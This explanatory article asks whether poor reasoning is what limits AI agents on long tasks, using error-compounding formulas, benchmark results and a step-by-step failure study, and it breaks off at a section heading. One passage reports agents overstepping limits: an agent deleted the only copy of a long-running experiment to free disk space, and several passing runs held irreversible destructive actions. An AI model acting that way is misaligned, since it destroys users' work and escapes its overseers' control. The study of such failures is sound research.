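# Is reasoning the main bottleneck for AI agents on long tasks?

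## What does it mean to say that reasoning is the bottleneck?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Companies now use agents for software, research and office chores. Agents do well on short tasks but fail more often on longer ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own estimate that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

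One common explanation for why AI agents fail at long tasks is that they reason badly. On this view, they can't keep track of their objectives and plans, test them against what happens, and revise them. Whether that is right depends a lot on what "reasoning" and "bottleneck" mean, and people who make the claim don't all use these words in the same way.

### The agent loop

Suppose a parent asks an agent to book a dentist's appointment this week. The goal is the outcome the parent wants, which is an appointment they can attend. The agent first observes by reading the request and opening the calendar. Then it "thinks", meaning that the model writes text about what it has found and what to do next. It uses this text to form a plan, an ordered set of steps for reaching the goal: find a free afternoon, check the dentist's openings, book one, and enter it in the calendar. The agent takes the first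 step, gets the result, updates its picture of the situation, and starts the loop again.

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, carries out its written commands and selects the text it receives at each step. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so on a long enough run the harness has to shorten or drop older material. The full record of the agent's thoughts, actions and observations, in order, is called the trajectory. Researchers read trajectories to find out where a run went wrong.

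Suppose the agent has settled on Thursday at three, then opens an email from the school saying it will close early that day, so the parent has to collect a child at three. The goal is the same, but the plan no longer works. An agent that sticks to the plan will book the appointment and enter it in the calendar correctly, but it will fail at the task because the appointment conflicts with the pickup.

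This resembles a real test. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks in workspaces with competing sources of data and messy files, including emails, calendar exports, receipts and PDFs (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. Agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of the cases that required it, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

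### Two senses of "reasoning"

In the narrow sense, reasoning is the intermediate text, or chain of thought, that a model produces before it answers or acts. The industry term "reasoning models" usually refers to models that write such text at length. In the broad sense, reasoning means maintaining, testing and revising beliefs, plans and goals during a task. In the example of the dentist's appointment, reasoning in the narrow sense is the paragraph that the model writes after opening the school's email. In the broad sense, what matters is whether the model then drops the Thursday booking.

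The claim that reasoning is the bottleneck refers to reasoning in the broad sense. An agent could write three sensible pages about the school's email and still keep the appointment, or drop it after writing one line.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) reports that a longer chain of thought can make models worse at state tracking, which means keeping an accurate record of how things stand after a series of changes. On a test called PermutationProbe, models that could use tools reached 76–94% accuracy, against 17–42% for models that relied on chain of thought alone. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% at a depth between 19 and 31. Further training on reasoning traces of the best length added less than three percentage points, which Yiu takes as a sign that the architecture limits accuracy.

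State tracking is a small part of what a long task demands, so this result is limited evidence. Still, an agent that uses a program to track state is arguably reasoning better in the broad sense while writing less. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), an analysis of agents' long-run decisions, makes a related distinction between choosing each step well and planning ahead.

### The argument for the claim

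Put as an argument, the claim runs like this:

1. Long tasks contain surprises.
2. Some of these surprises invalidate the plan.
3. An agent that can't notice this and revise its plan will fail, however well it performs single steps.

So an agent needs reasoning, in the broad sense, to complete long tasks.

The first premise is most plausible for open-ended work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made this point in an April 2026 interview, transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He said that when a mathematical problem needs a year of work, it may be clear what would count as solving it, but what to do on the first day is wide open. Any plan made that day will be partly a guess.

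But a task can be long without involving surprises. In *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview from June 2025, Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, gives translating old COBOL software into Python as an example of a good job for agents. It is a lot of boring work, and it's clear when someone has done it correctly. An agent could fail at such a job just by making slips, even if its plan was sound throughout.

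A bigger problem is that the three premises show only that revising plans is *necessary* for long tasks with surprises, and other things are necessary too. An agent can't revise its plan in light of the school's email if the email has dropped out of its context window, or if its harness never gave it access to the inbox. Replacing "notice and revise" with "remember" in the third premise would give an equally good argument that memory is the bottleneck. To conclude that reasoning is the bottleneck, the argument needs a fourth premise, that today's agents lose more performance through bad revision than through anything else. Establishing that premise requires measurements of actual agents, not just analysis of what tasks require.

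### Who holds it

OpenAI's account of progress includes something like this claim. In July 2024 the company was using a five-level scale, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists in order, citing Bloomberg: chatbots, reasoners (human-level problem-solving), agents (systems that can take actions), innovators and organizations. Two months later Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave that order a causal reading in Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), saying that the exciting thing about level two is that "it enables level three relatively quickly".

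As a forecast, this has held up fairly well. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Agents did follow reasoners, but that doesn't show what holds agents back now, since whatever made them possible may no longer be what they lack.

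McGrew has made the most sweeping version of the case. In January 2025, in the Y Combinator Startup Podcast episode *How To Build The AGI Future*, he said that people at the leading laboratories had for years seen reasoning as the remaining gap on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most mental work). He defined reasoning as a coherent chain of thought "steadily making progress on a problem over a long period of time" (quoted from VoiceTube's subtitles). This definition starts with the narrow sense of reasoning, a chain of thought, but comes close to the broad sense by including steady progress over a long period.

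McGrew's explanation is that reasoning helps agents mainly by making them more reliable, rather than by helping them revise plans. Nobody will wait five hours for an agent unless the result works. His rule of thumb is that going from 90% to 99% reliability, or from 99% to 99.9%, takes perhaps ten times as much computation. Laboratories used to get that increase in reliability only by training bigger models, but now they can also let a model think for longer. If this explanation is right, poor reasoning is better seen as a cause of agents' unreliability than as a rival explanation for their failures.

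By June 2025 McGrew was arguing that current AI rests on three fundamental ideas: transformers (the neural network design behind today's language models), pre-training on ever larger amounts of data, and reasoning. He expected no new fundamental ideas by 2035, though he rather hoped to be wrong. His claim is about AI in general, so agents may still have other weaknesses on long tasks, and he named a couple himself. He wanted better architectures, partly so that models could handle longer context and use it better, and he treated it as an open question whether an agent could pick up a codebase where another agent had left it the day before.

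Pachocki comes closer to the claim about long tasks. His interviewer asked what would have to happen before agents could manage jobs of a hundred steps. He answered that much of it is about models becoming intelligent enough to recognise whether they are making progress, which is almost word for word the broad sense of reasoning. But he added that some of the work is just practical, such as making sure the model can get at the context, files and infrastructure it needs.

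Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized this technology for well over a decade, agrees that reasoning is a core problem. But he sees this as a reason to look for alternatives to language models altogether, whereas McGrew thinks the problem has been solved and the solution now needs scaling. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* (2026), Marcus cites a review by researchers at Caltech and Stanford that catalogues reasoning failures in language models, including those sold as reasoning systems. (He discloses that one of the review's authors once worked with him at a start-up.)

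Marcus also means something different by reasoning. His complaint goes back to a 2012 article in which he criticized deep learning for having no obvious way to represent causes or perform logical inferences. A model could be poor at formal logic and still notice that the school closes early. Even a thorough list of reasoning failures doesn't show how many long tasks fail because of them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, offers a less tidy picture. Its report, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, describes the state of AI as of September 2025 and draws on a literature review, a workshop and interviews with experts. The summary, AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, covers these limitations:

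- tasks whose results are hard to verify
- tasks that take people a long time
- messy and complex environments
- reliability, since small errors over many steps can add up to large failures
- adaptability, or learning on the job, for which some experts thought continual learning after deployment essential
- original insight

Reasoning isn't an item on this list, but parts of it appear under several items, such as "self-correcting along the way" under long tasks and dealing with unexpected obstacles under complex environments. The list also mixes what needs explaining, such as trouble with long tasks, with what might explain it, such as unreliability. The experts were mostly people who think scaling up language models could be enough to reach AGI, so critics like Marcus had little influence on it.

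AISI concludes that automating most mental work will require advances "on all fronts". This is compatible with there being a single main bottleneck today, because one front may matter most now even if all of them matter eventually.

### What makes something a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the factor whose improvement would raise success most while the others stay as they are. Write $S$ for an agent's success rate and $S_i$ for its success rate after an improvement in factor $i$ alone. The gain is

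$$\Delta_i = S_i - S$$

and the bottleneck is the factor with the largest $\Delta_i$. The definition hides a choice, which is how big an improvement to compare. Nobody has a unit in which a bit more planning equals a bit more memory. The simplest way round this is to compare complete repairs, as if one could cure all the planning faults, or all the memory faults, and leave everything else alone.

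Counting which fault occurs most often can misidentify the bottleneck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts a long task 100 times and succeeds in 30. The first thing to go wrong is a planning fault in 40 runs, a memory fault in 18, and a slip in carrying out a step in 12. Planning faults come first in 40 of the 70 failures, but in 30 of those 40 runs, an agent that dropped its bad plan would later have forgotten something essential and failed anyway.

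| Faults in the run | Runs | Successes if planning is cured | Successes if memory is cured | Successes if execution is cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Planning only | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning, then memory | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory only | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Execution only | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40** | **48** | **42** |

Fixing planning saves 10 runs, fixing execution saves 12 and fixing memory saves 18. Memory is therefore the bottleneck, even though planning is the most common cause of failure.

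Now suppose someone fixes memory. The 30 runs that had two faults now have only the planning fault, so fixing planning as well raises the number of successful runs from 48 to 88. Planning has become the bottleneck without getting any worse. Fixing it adds either 10 successful runs or 40, depending on what else already works, so a claim about "the" bottleneck applies to a particular agent, on particular tasks, at a particular time.

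Ewington-Pitsos made this kind of comparison in *ShellBench*, running 12 models in 5 harnesses. The choice of harness barely mattered on average, with scores ranging from 42.9% to 45.2%, while the choice of model mattered more. But Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another, UA.News reports, and the harness generally made more difference for the stronger models. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because a better model may also use its context window better and make fewer slips.

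### What could count as evidence

The most direct evidence comes from researchers who read trajectories, then sort and count the failures by what went wrong. In the school pick-up example, the 79.5% figure shows that agents failed to allow for the child, but not why. An agent may never have found the relevant information (a failure of information-gathering), found it and lost it again (memory), or had it in view and not connected it with the task (reasoning). Only the trajectories could show which of these happened. Even a perfect sorting would have the same problem as the invented runs, because a count of first faults doesn't show what would have happened next.

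Experiments that supply what an agent lacks come closer to measuring $\Delta_i$. A researcher gives the agent a correct plan, a reliable memory or better feedback, keeps everything else fixed, and measures how much the success rate rises. The tools in Yiu's tests are a small example, since they did work that the models otherwise had to do in text. But such help usually supplies more than one thing. A correct plan for the dentist's appointment would say "book Friday", which already reflects the news about the school that the agent would otherwise have had to find. A large gain from a supplied plan may therefore exceed what better planning alone would achieve.

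Trends across models are the third source of evidence and the hardest to interpret. If models that reason better also complete longer tasks, that fits the claim, but such a trend can leave a lot unsettled, as OpenAI figures reported by TechRadar show. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour assignments and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour ones. The gap barely changed in percentage points, from 10 to 11, but the success rate on the longer assignments went from a bit over half the rate on the shorter ones to about three quarters. Success also varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing software for inference and serving systems.

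## Why does the ability to correct mistakes matter more as tasks get longer?

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right will make about two mistakes on a task of 100 steps. If a single mistake can ruin the task, the agent will usually fail unless it can catch and undo its mistakes.

### The basic formula

Suppose a task has $n$ steps. At each step the agent has a chance $e$ of making a serious error, meaning one that will ruin the task unless the agent undoes it. Let $r$ be the chance that the agent notices the error and undoes it. Each step then does lasting damage with probability $e(1-r)$. If the steps are independent of one another, the agent gets through all of them with probability

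$$P = (1 - e(1-r))^n$$

Here is what that gives for an agent that makes a serious error on 2% of its steps ($e = 0.02$):

| Chance of undoing an error ($r$) | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 13% | under 0.01% | 34 steps |
| 0.5 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 0.9 | 98% | 82% | 14% | 346 steps |

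Compared with undoing no errors, undoing nine in ten makes success 1.2 times as likely on a 10-step task and six times as likely on a 100-step task. The gain in percentage points rises from 16 at 10 steps to 69 at 100, then falls to 14 at 1,000, because even a 90% correction rate leaves too many errors on a very long task.

To have a 50% chance of completing a 1,000-step task, the agent needs its rate of lasting errors, $e(1-r)$, to be about 0.0007, or one in roughly 1,400 steps. If it still errs on 2% of steps, it has to undo 96.5% of its errors. For 100 steps it would have to undo only 65% of them, and for 34 steps it wouldn't have to undo any.

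The last column of the table adapts a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The paper shows that an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$, and cannot correct itself, has a success rate of $s$ on tasks of $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. To account for correction, the table replaces $p$ with $1 - e(1-r)$, where $e is the chance of an error at each step and $r$ is the share of errors the agent undoes. The agent then succeeds half the time on tasks of roughly $0.69/(e(1-r))$ steps, so halving the share of errors left uncorrected doubles that length. Raising the share of errors undone from 90% to 95% does this, as does raising it from 98% to 99%.

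The version without correction, $(1-e)^n$, is well known from an argument against language models. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Meta, made the argument in his slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). His $e$ is the chance that any one token (a word or piece of a word) takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. He concluded that such models "are doomed" without a major redesign. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that the formula assumes errors are independent, occur at a constant rate and cannot be repaired.

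A constant failure rate is a reasonable first approximation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a fixed chance of failure per minute of human working time fits one set of results well, though he later argued in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably falls. Including $r$ allows for repair. The independence assumption fits agents less well.

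### When one error leads to another

Errors can cluster because models repeat them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small language models just after a tool call had failed. The failed call was never the model's most likely next action before the failure, but afterwards it was on a large fraction of test items. Sinha and colleagues also found that planting errors in a model's history made its later steps less accurate, although letting the model think before answering reduced this effect.

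To allow for clustering, let $a$ be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and $b$ the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one. Once a string of errors has begun, each further step extends it with probability $b$ and ends it with probability $1-b$. The string therefore lasts exactly $k$ steps with probability $b^{k-1}(1-b)$, and its mean length is

$$\frac{1}{1-b}$$

Now let $w$ be the long-run share of steps that are wrong. A wrong step follows either a correct step (with probability $a$) or a wrong one (with probability $b$), so $w = a(1-w) + bw$. Solving for $w$ gives

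$$w = \frac{a}{a + 1 - b}$$

With $a = 0.03$ and $b = 0.4$, a string of errors lasts 1.7 steps on average and 4.8% of all steps are wrong. With $b = 0.9$, a string lasts 10 steps on average and 23% of steps are wrong, nearly five times the share, even though the agent is no more likely to make an error after a correct step. For software tasks, $b = 0.4$ is more realistic. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured error rates of 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one.

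If two agents make the same number of errors overall, the one whose errors cluster will have more perfect runs, because its errors fall in fewer runs. Yiu makes this point about chains of thought, in which an error was about three times as likely after another error. An agent with $a = 0.03$ and $b = 0.9$ gets about 23% of its steps wrong overall, but has about a 5% chance of 100 correct steps in a row. If its errors were independent and occurred at the same overall rate, that chance would be practically zero. So only $a$ matters for a task that tolerates no errors, but $b$ matters a great deal when a task can survive a brief lapse.

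The two-rate formula has some direct support from a simpler setting. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models the same question. They measured how often a model kept a right answer and how often it fixed a wrong one, then used an equation of the same form to predict its accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. In the notation used here, accuracy settles at $(1-b)/(a+1-b)$, regardless of where it started.

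An agent that keeps reconsidering will also sometimes "correct" something that was right, which $r$ does not account for. Suppose an agent with $a = 0.03$ and $b = 0.4$ starts second-guessing itself so much that $a$ doubles to 0.06. Even if it now follows every wrong step with a right one, 5.7% of its steps will be wrong, up from 4.8%.

### Telling accuracy from correction

In the basic formula, halving $e$ has the same effect as raising $r$ from 0 to 0.5. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and corrects nothing succeeds on 37% of 100-step tasks, and so does an agent that errs on 2% and corrects half of its errors. Their success rates also match at every other task length, so measuring success more precisely or on more tasks can't distinguish them. A steep drop in success rate on longer tasks therefore isn't enough to show that an agent is bad at correcting its mistakes.

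The two-rate formula has the same ambiguity. Starting from $a = 0.03$ and $b = 0.9$, either halving $a$ or lowering $b$ to 0.8 cuts the share of wrong steps from 23% to 13%. Here, though, a researcher with a step-by-step record could tell the two changes apart, because runs of errors would average ten steps after halving $a$ and five after lowering $b$.

Such a record helps only if the scoring allows for recovery. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, gave five open-weight models chains of tool calls in which each call depended on earlier results. They compared every call with one fixed list of correct answers. After a wrong value, a model had almost no way to match the list again, because it couldn't see the numbers the tools used in their calculations. No model recovered in any of the 580 opportunities. Under this scoring, a model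 that corrects itself 20% of the time produces the same data as one that never does. The researchers learned more by rescoring each call on whether it correctly continued from the value the model actually held.

Some evidence also suggests that $e$ and $r$ don't improve together. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, describes a comparison of three older models answering questions without outside help. GPT-3.5, with an initial accuracy of 66%, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model, with 94%, corrected only 16.7%. If neither model changed any right answers to wrong ones, the stronger model would still end up wrong only about 5% of the time, against 25% for GPT-3.5. A strong model may have already stopped making the mistakes that are easy to catch. If so, $r$ can fall because $e$ improves, and comparing two agents' correction rates is not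 very informative unless their errors are similarly hard to correct.

### Errors that can't be undone

An agent can cancel a dentist's appointment it booked by mistake, but it can't unsend an email to the whole school. If each of $n$ steps has a probability $e$ of a serious error, and a share $u$ of those errors is irreversible, then even an agent that corrects all the others can't have a success rate above $(1-eu)^n$. With $e = 0.02$ and $u = 0.05$, that limit is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The only remedy for irreversible errors is to prevent them, for instance by checking before acting.

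An error can become irreversible if the agent doesn't find it soon enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, illustrate this with invented numbers. An agent makes an error on 3% of steps, and each error it hasn't yet fixed has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. With no chance of recovery, the agent has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, that rises to about 60%.

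Their calculation fits the basic formula. At each step after a mistake, the agent has a 25% chance of recovery and a 5% chance of permanent failure, so it recovers in five cases out of six, which makes $r$ about 0.83. Putting that and $e = 0.03$ into the basic formula gives 61%. $r$ therefore depends partly on the environment, and the same agent will have a lower $r$ wherever mistakes do permanent harm more quickly.

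It can be hard to tell which errors are irreversible. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls an error unrecoverable if nobody observed the agent recovering from it, though recovery may have been possible.

Attempts to correct mistakes can also cause new ones. Suppose an agent books an appointment but the confirmation gets lost. If the agent reasonably tries again, it books a second appointment. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

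### The cost of correction and the size of a step

The basic formula leaves out the time and computation needed to correct errors, which is often a reasonable approximation. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that when agents recovered from an error, they typically took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Recoveries that short add little work for an agent that makes two errors in 100 steps. But the slowest recoveries took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks, which could use up the time or computation available. The agent can also make new mistakes during the extra steps.

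The recovery rate $r$ also changes as the work grows. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents could try again after failing a check on part of their task. With three further checks allowed, they recovered 84.4% of the time on the smallest workloads and 69.6% on workloads about sixteen times as large. The share of failures left uncorrected thus roughly doubled, from 15.6% to 30.4%, which halves the length of task an agent can manage under the basic formula. Measured recovery rates also depend heavily on the model and on what counts as an error. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps.

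A more basic difficulty is that there is no standard definition of a step. Suppose an agent mistypes a command, sees the error message and retypes it correctly. If each command is a step, the agent made one error and corrected it. If "install the program" is a single step, the agent made no error. So whether the correction shows up in $r$ or $e$ depends on how a researcher divides the task into steps.

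Counting tokens, as LeCun did, goes to the other extreme. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens and context largely determines the rest, so treating every token as equally risky greatly overstates how fast success declines. Actions also differ in risk. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent took 98 actions, but the damage came from the only two that changed the outside world, renaming an account and messaging the wrong person.

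One partial solution is to count the fewest actions that would complete the task, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does. By this count, buying a pair of headphones online takes eight actions, even if an agent clicks the wrong thing several times. This distinguishes long tasks from short tasks done badly. But the count describes only the task, so researchers still have to decide what counts as one error or one recovery by the agent.

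### Does correction require reasoning?

The arithmetic strongly suggests that correction is valuable on long tasks, but it doesn't show that poor reasoning keeps $r$ low. Correcting a mistake also requires feedback that reveals it, memory of what the feedback refers to, and a repair that doesn't introduce a new mistake. If reasoning and each of these three steps succeed 90% of the time, given that the others do, $r$ is only about 66%.

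Suppose instead that the agent sees signs of trouble for only half of its errors. Then $r$ can't exceed 0.5, and an agent with $e = 0.02$ has at most a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, however well it interprets those signs. Better reasoning could still help if the agent looks for more signs instead of waiting for them, but only where there is something to find, such as a test to run or a record to check.

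Correction can even work with very little reasoning. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, that took more than a million steps. They split the puzzle into single moves and sampled answers for each move until one answer was ahead of every other by $k$ votes. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and all its wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the vote comes out right with probability

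$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, requiring an answer to lead by two votes cuts the error rate per step from 2% to about 0.04%. This is below the 0.07% needed for even odds of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Relatively small models that don't produce long chains of thought were enough, and no model had to notice a mistake or revise a plan.

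The method works only if someone has already divided the task into steps and the right answer to each step is more likely than any wrong one. Voting removes random slips, but not mistakes that every voter shares. If none of the voters had received the school's email about closing early, they would all choose Thursday at three.

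## Where do long runs go wrong, and do agents recover?

Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 runs step by step to see where agents go wrong and whether they recover. Of these, 1,851 were in computer use, which here means carrying out tasks by typing commands in a terminal. Another 565 were in software engineering, where agents fixed reported problems in real code, and 102 were in science, where they analysed biological data. The software and computer-use runs averaged around 30 steps, and the longest had 200. They came from five models of the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 generation, so today's agents may do better.

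### Marking and sorting the mistakes

A step counted as a mistake only if it met three conditions. The agent had to commit to something, rather than just read a file. The decision had to be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and it had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task.

In the dentist example, the agent makes a mistake when it enters the appointment in the calendar after reading the school's email. Booking it for Thursday isn't a mistake if the agent had no reason to check the inbox first.

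Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. For software and computer-use runs, the researchers also took labels for every step from existing datasets, then checked and standardized them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then received the software and computer-use runs with their 6,967 mistakes already marked, and assigned each mistake to one of 88 categories in ten families. It also labeled each one as a root fault, meaning a fresh mistake, or a symptom of an earlier one. For example, if an agent wrongly assumes that Thursday is free and the calendar then rejects the appointment three times, the assumption is a root fault and the three failed attempts are symptoms.

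| Family of mistakes | Share of all mistakes | Share of the family that are root faults | Share of all root faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action (e.g. invalid commands, repeated actions) | 45.1% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning (e.g. false assumptions, wrong diagnoses) | 10.8% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 11% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% | 2% |
| Five other families | 12.0% | 42% | 11% |

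Action faults are the most common, but only 35% of them are root faults. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the most common faults are not the ones that cause failure. The last column, calculated from their figures, only partly supports this. Action faults are still the largest family among root faults, although planning and reasoning faults together make up a larger share, about 41%.

First mistakes give the conclusion better support. In the 1,122 runs that had one, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning 46% of the time and was an action fault 24% of the time. The other seven families made up the remaining 30%. Reasoning and planning mistakes are therefore the most common way for runs to start going wrong, but they came first in less than half of these runs.

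The 46% also doesn't measure reasoning in the broad sense. It includes agents that started with a hopeless strategy, which is a failure to make a good plan rather than to revise one. Some failures to revise fall into other families. Repeatedly rerunning a failed command unchanged counts as an action fault, and recognising trouble but carrying on as before counts as a fault of "metacognition", a family with 4.3% of all mistakes.

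### What happens after the first mistake

In 69.5% of runs with at least one mistake, the agent never recovered, meaning that it never completed the task. This is a stricter measure than the correction rate $r$ in the previous section, which concerned single errors, since an agent may correct its first mistake and still fail because of a later one.

An agent can also pass the test after doing damage, because only the final outcome counts. One agent that ran out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and its run still passed. A separate safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Between 3 and 14 of the runs that passed included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them.

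According to the model judges, agents never noticed their first mistake in 38.5% of runs and carried on without correcting it in 72.6%. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Rahman and colleagues say a run has the "failure signature" when the agent does not recover from a mistake, does not notice it and carries on. All three occurred together in 13.7% of runs, less than the roughly 19% expected if they were unrelated (0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726). One reason is that the agents that failed to notice their mistakes were often the ones that recovered.

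The pooled recovery rate also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. About three quarters of the runs with a first mistake were in computer use, where agents recovered in 19% of runs, compared with 72% in software. If the two had equal weight, the share of runs that never recovered would be about 55% instead of 69.5%.

Mistakes also clustered in computer use. A step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one, compared with 3.0% and 40.4% in software.

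These figures don't show that each error caused the next, because they combine easy and hard runs. Suppose half of an agent's runs contain no errors, and in the other half it gets a fifth of its steps wrong at random. Its error rate will be 20% after a wrong step but only about 9% after a correct one, even though no error causes another. Since more than half of the software and computer-use runs had no wrong steps, some of the measured jump must come from this mixing. Mixing probably doesn't explain all of it, because in the software runs that did contain errors, roughly a tenth of the steps were wrong, far below the 40% error rate after a wrong step.

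As a run goes on, a larger share of its mistakes result from earlier ones. Root faults made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. About 84% of failed runs in software and computer use ended on a step that the annotators considered correct, so the end of a failed run is a poor place to look for the cause.

### Does feedback matter more than noticing?

Results from software and computer-use tasks complicate the claim that agents fail because they reason badly. In their reasoning, software agents missed 76% of their first mistakes, yet they solved 72% of their tasks. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. The same five models produced both sets of runs, so the difference is unlikely to come from one group of models reasoning better.

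Rahman and colleagues suggest that recovery depends on feedback from the environment. In software tasks, a failing test or an error report reveals the mistake, and a passing test confirms the fix. Many terminal tasks have no comparable check, so an agent can detect that something is wrong but be unable to tell whether it has fixed it. If this explanation is correct, better tests might help agents on these tasks more than better reasoning would.

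Within each domain, agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed their mistake. Computer-use agents recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they didn't, and in software there was no difference. Most of the mistakes that agents noticed were in computer use, where recovery was rare either way, so combining the domains makes noticing look harmful.

This doesn't quite show that noticing is useless, because agents may be more likely to notice the most damaging mistakes, which are harder to repair. The judges also looked for an acknowledgement in the agent's written reasoning, so an agent that saw a failed test and fixed its code without mentioning the mistake could count as never having noticed it. That agent would have done what reasoning in the broad sense requires, while showing no reasoning about the mistake in the narrow sense.

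The evidence that feedback helps agents recover is also incomplete. Nobody varied the feedback while keeping the tasks the same, and terminals also print error messages. Among runs with at least one wrong step, computer-use agents averaged 7.5 wrong steps and software agents averaged 2.8, so the computer-use tasks may simply have been harder to rescue.

Rahman and colleagues also argue that recovery depends on the task and its feedback rather than the harness, because the same pattern appeared under all four harnesses they examined. But only one of the four, mini-SWE-agent, ran both software and computer-use tasks, so the effects of task and harness are hard to separate. The researchers call their findings on recovery, noticing and differences between domains "directional" because the samples are smaller, and they still mark some of these analyses as pending.

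### Scout and the value of a second attempt

If agents rarely catch their own mistakes, another model might do it for them. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a run. The best of six leading models identified the exact step in only 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs, although they came within three steps about half the time.

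The researchers then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to judge every step of a run. It first learned from written explanations of why each step was right or wrong, and then from rewards for its own judgements. For a failed run the reward was

$$0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout recognised as correct, $R_i$ is the share of wrong steps that it recognised as wrong, and $v$ is 1 if it correctly judged that the run contained a mistake and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two shares prevents an easy way of cheating. Most steps are correct, so a model could approve every step and still score 0.5 on the average of $R_c$ and $R_i$. Their product would be zero.

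Scout located first mistakes better than much larger models. The researchers also used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. The rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on the science tasks.

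The first of these gains is large, but it amounts to only seven or eight tasks because Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89. When Gemini 3 Flash, an ordinary model without this training, made the choices on SWE-bench Verified, the score was 77.4%, about three tasks in 500 below Scout's.

Scout chose among finished attempts and never alerted agents to mistakes during a run, so it could only help on tasks that the agent had solved at least once. The gains are therefore evidence that agents are unreliable from one attempt to the next, rather than that they would recover if someone pointed out their errors. Rahman and colleagues suggest using a verifier during the run, which would test more directly whether agents recover.

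### Why other studies blame different things

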